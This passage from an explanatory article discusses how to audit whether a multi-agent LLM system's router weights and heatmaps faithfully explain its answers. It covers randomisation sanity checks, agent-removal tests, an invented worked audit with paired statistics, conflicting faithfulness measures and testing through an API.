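Removal scores from different retrained systems may not be directly comparable. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the highest and lowest possible values of one such score, an average over several removals, depend on the model. A score of 0.3 may therefore be near the maximum for one system and mediocre for another. The paper proposes rescaling each score between these limits. This takes a lot of computation for long texts, but three agents can be removed in only six orders, so an auditor can try them all.

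### Randomise the router's parameters

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned parameters of image classifiers with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact. With some explanation methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several groups of layers, although the ranking of the pixels, including whether they counted for or against the prediction, had completely changed. An edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network, produced very similar pictures.

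The same procedure works for a router, but the result needs a different interpretation. Routing weights are the router's own output, so randomizing its parameters will almost certainly change them. The test is whether the new heatmap still looks convincing. In many routers, a pretrained text encoder gives similar questions similar vectors, and a small scoring layer turns those vectors into weights. Even if the scoring layer is random, similar questions will tend to get similar weights. If the rows are sorted by topic, the heatmap may therefore show neat blocks even though the router has learned nothing about the agents.

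An auditor can show people pairs of heatmaps, one from the trained router and one from the randomised router, and ask them to pick the trained one. If they are right about half the time, the heatmap's appearance is no evidence that the router learned anything useful. The agents' names should stay on the columns, since heatmaps are convincing partly because the names seem to match the questions.

A developer can also adapt Adebayo and colleagues' random-label test by training a router on shuffled records of which agent did well on which question. If this router produces the same heatmap as the original, the pattern can't come from knowledge of which agent suits which question.

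A failed randomisation test doesn't rule out every use of the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the data, and that two methods with different results in the original study both passed a modified version of the test. Chaszczewicz explains that a network's structure alone can produce sensible-looking maps for some tasks. The auditor should therefore include questions on which a trained router and a random one ought to behave very differently, such as legal questions that contain many numbers.

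### An invented audit of 400 questions

A hypothetical system answers tenants' questions using a law agent with an average weight of 0.6, an arithmetic agent with 0.3 and a contract agent with 0.1. Only the contract agent can read the tenant's contract. All three run on every question, and the program writes their weights into the aggregator's prompt. The auditor tests the system on 400 questions, of which it answers 300 (75%) correctly, and counts how many answers differ from the original run.

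| Change | Answers that differ |
|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | 12 |
| Uniform weights | 12 |
| Shuffled weights | 16 |
| No law agent | 24 |
| No arithmetic agent | 32 |
| No contract agent | 80 |

Uniform weights change the same number of answers as a repeat run. Shuffled weights change four more, but the standard error of that difference is roughly the square root of 12 + 16, or 5.3, so noise could easily account for it. The weights could still have an effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to about 14 additional answers, or 3.6% of the questions. But any such effect is small compared with that of removing the contract agent, which changes 68 more answers than a repeat run.

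The agents' ranking by weight is the reverse of their ranking by the effect of removing them. The law agent would have the brightest column in a heatmap, but removing it matters least. This may be because the aggregator can supply most of the relevant law itself, whereas it can't supply the contents of the tenant's contract.

The contract agent's weight could still be informative if it rose when the contract mattered. Suppose 43 of the 80 changed answers were among the 200 questions where this agent had its highest weights, and 37 were among the other 200. The rates are 21.5% and 18.5%, a difference of 3 percentage points with a standard error of 4. This is not clear evidence that the weight rises when the system needs the contract.

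**Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure.** The standard error of an accuracy of 75% on 400 questions is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

If the auditor treats the original run and the run with shuffled weights as two separate samples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 3.1 points. The accuracies would have to differ by about 6 points, or 24 questions, before the auditor could rule out chance. Only 16 answers changed, so the accuracies can't differ by more than 4 points, and the auditor could not have detected an effect this way.

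A paired comparison compares the two runs' answers to each question. The 384 questions with unchanged answers don't contribute to the difference in accuracy, so the auditor looks only at the other 16. If 9 answers went from right to wrong, 6 from wrong to right and 1 from one wrong answer to another, the loss is 3 questions, or 0.75 points. The standard error is about 1 point, compared with 3.1 for an unpaired comparison. If 14 answers had become wrong and only 1 had become right, the loss would have been 3.25 points, which only the paired comparison would have detected.

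These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If many of them concern the same contract, the system may get them all right or all wrong together, and the real uncertainty is larger. To account for this, Jiang and colleagues resampled 421 groups of problems instead of single decisions in their audit of confidence-based routing. Their 95% interval for the accuracy of the most confident agent's answer was 47.7% to 51.9%. Treating all 9,653 decisions as independent would have given an interval about half as wide.

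### How the tests can mislead

**Agents can duplicate each other.** Removing them one at a time then makes each look unimportant. Using comprehensiveness and sufficiency together helps detect this. If an agent's report is enough alone but the system does just as well without it, another agent or the aggregator probably has the same information. The next step is to remove agents in pairs.

**A missing report can disrupt the aggregator.** According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a removal test is valid only if the model was trained on inputs with similar changes. Few commercial LLMs can meet this condition for missing agent reports, so an auditor should try several kinds of removal.

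Basu and Chakraborty show how much the method of removal can matter. They tested seven LLMs on four English tasks and compared the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest with 50 random sets of the same size. They either deleted the remaining tokens or replaced them with words from other examples. On e-SNLI, the tokens that attention ranked highest in a Llama 3.2 model beat 86.4% of the random sets with deletion but only 42.6% with replacement. For a Qwen 2.5 model, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much more convincing because the two methods agree. In a multi-agent system, the auditor could leave out an agent's report, replace it with a neutral sentence or use the same agent's report on another question. If all three give a similar result, it probably doesn't come from the method of removal.

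**With few agents, a rank correlation is weak evidence.** Two unrelated rankings of three agents agree perfectly one time in six. Even with four agents, a perfect correlation is not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the auditor needs at least five agents. In the invented audit, the complete reversal of the ranking is therefore weak evidence of a general tendency, but the number of answers that changed without the contract agent is much stronger evidence.

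**A hard threshold can hide an effect or create one.** Changing a weight without crossing the threshold does nothing, which would wrongly suggest that the weight has no influence. Making the weights uniform can create an effect. With three agents at 0.33 each and a threshold of 0.5, none would run, and the answers might change because the aggregator has no reports. A better test is to keep the number of active agents the same and choose them at random.

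**Measures of faithfulness can contradict each other.** The system with agents A, B and C from the discussion of Shapley values shows this, with accuracy in place of probability. Removing A lowers accuracy by 2 points and removing C lowers it by 12, so an explanation that names C scores better on comprehensiveness. But keeping only A lowers accuracy by 13 points and keeping only C lowers it by 17, so an explanation that names A scores better on sufficiency.

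Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted change in the output − actual change)²

They argue that these measures test different claims, so the right choice depends on what the explanation is meant to show. Comprehensiveness fits the claim that the answer depended on the law agent, and sufficiency fits the claim that the law agent's report was enough to produce the answer. Infidelity fits the claim that a weight of 0.6 means twice the effect of 0.3, because it tests the size of the predicted effect.

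This argument is persuasive, but a measure may work poorly even when it is used for the right claim. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with their own test, which uses random baselines, on step-by-step reasoning by ten LLMs. The two measures gave different results in 44% of cases. In 92% of those cases, raw comprehensiveness gave a positive result and their test did not, mostly because removing random steps did similar damage. The percentages depend on the cut-offs they chose, but the result is a good reason to include a random baseline.

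*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) tested seven measures of faithfulness on explanations written by LLMs. The researchers edited facts stored in the models so that two models would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both would answer that Rihanna is not a singer, but one had been edited to identify her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. A good measure should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the model's edit, but all seven often did no better than chance. Measures with continuous scores worked better than those with yes-or-no scores, which is a reason to estimate the probability of an answer as well as to count how often the answer changes.

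An auditor can check the removal test in a similar way. The developer gives one agent an invented fact that no other agent and no LLM could know, such as the deposit limit in a fictional city, and asks a question that depends on it. If removing that agent doesn't change the answer, something is wrong with the test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree, because one measure may rank an explanation method highest while another ranks it lowest.

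### Testing through an API

Many systems use commercial LLMs that are available only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts a prompt and returns a response. Most of the tests can still be run on these systems because they require control over the router and the reports, not over the agents' internals. For example, Ghosh and colleagues' gradient measure requires the router's internal values but treats the agents as black boxes.

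| What the auditor can do | Tests that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Read, change and retrain the router | All seven |
| Read and overwrite the weights, but not retrain the router | Tracing the effect of a changed weight, repeat runs, replacing the weights, removing agents, comparing rankings |
| Read the weights and rerun the aggregator with selected reports | Repeat runs, removing reports, comparing rankings |
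| See only the final answer | Repeat runs |

Noise is harder to control through an API, because the provider decides which hardware to use and which requests to process together. Some models also don't let users set the temperature. For this reason, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same task. The success rate was always close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements. Because a stable average can hide changes in individual results, the auditor should compare the answers question by question. It also helps to alternate between normal and altered runs, so that an unannounced update to the model doesn't affect only one kind of run.

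### Which tests each claim needs

A developer doesn't need to run every test to publish a heatmap. The four claims of transparency require different tests, and the last claim also requires changing the facts in the agents' reports.

| Claim | Tests it needs | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents the system called | Trace the weights and compare the selected agents with the log of calls | The log contains different agents |
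| What the router judged relevant | Trace the weights, repeat the runs, retrain with other seeds, randomise the parameters | The weights vary as much between seeds as between questions, or training on shuffled labels gives the same weights |
| Which agents shaped the answer | Repeat the runs, replace the weights, remove the top agents and keep only those, compare the rankings | Removing agents with high weights changes no more answers than removing the others |
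| Why the system gave this answer | The tests for which agents shaped the answer, plus changes to the facts in their reports | The answer stays the same when a fact it supposedly depends on changes |
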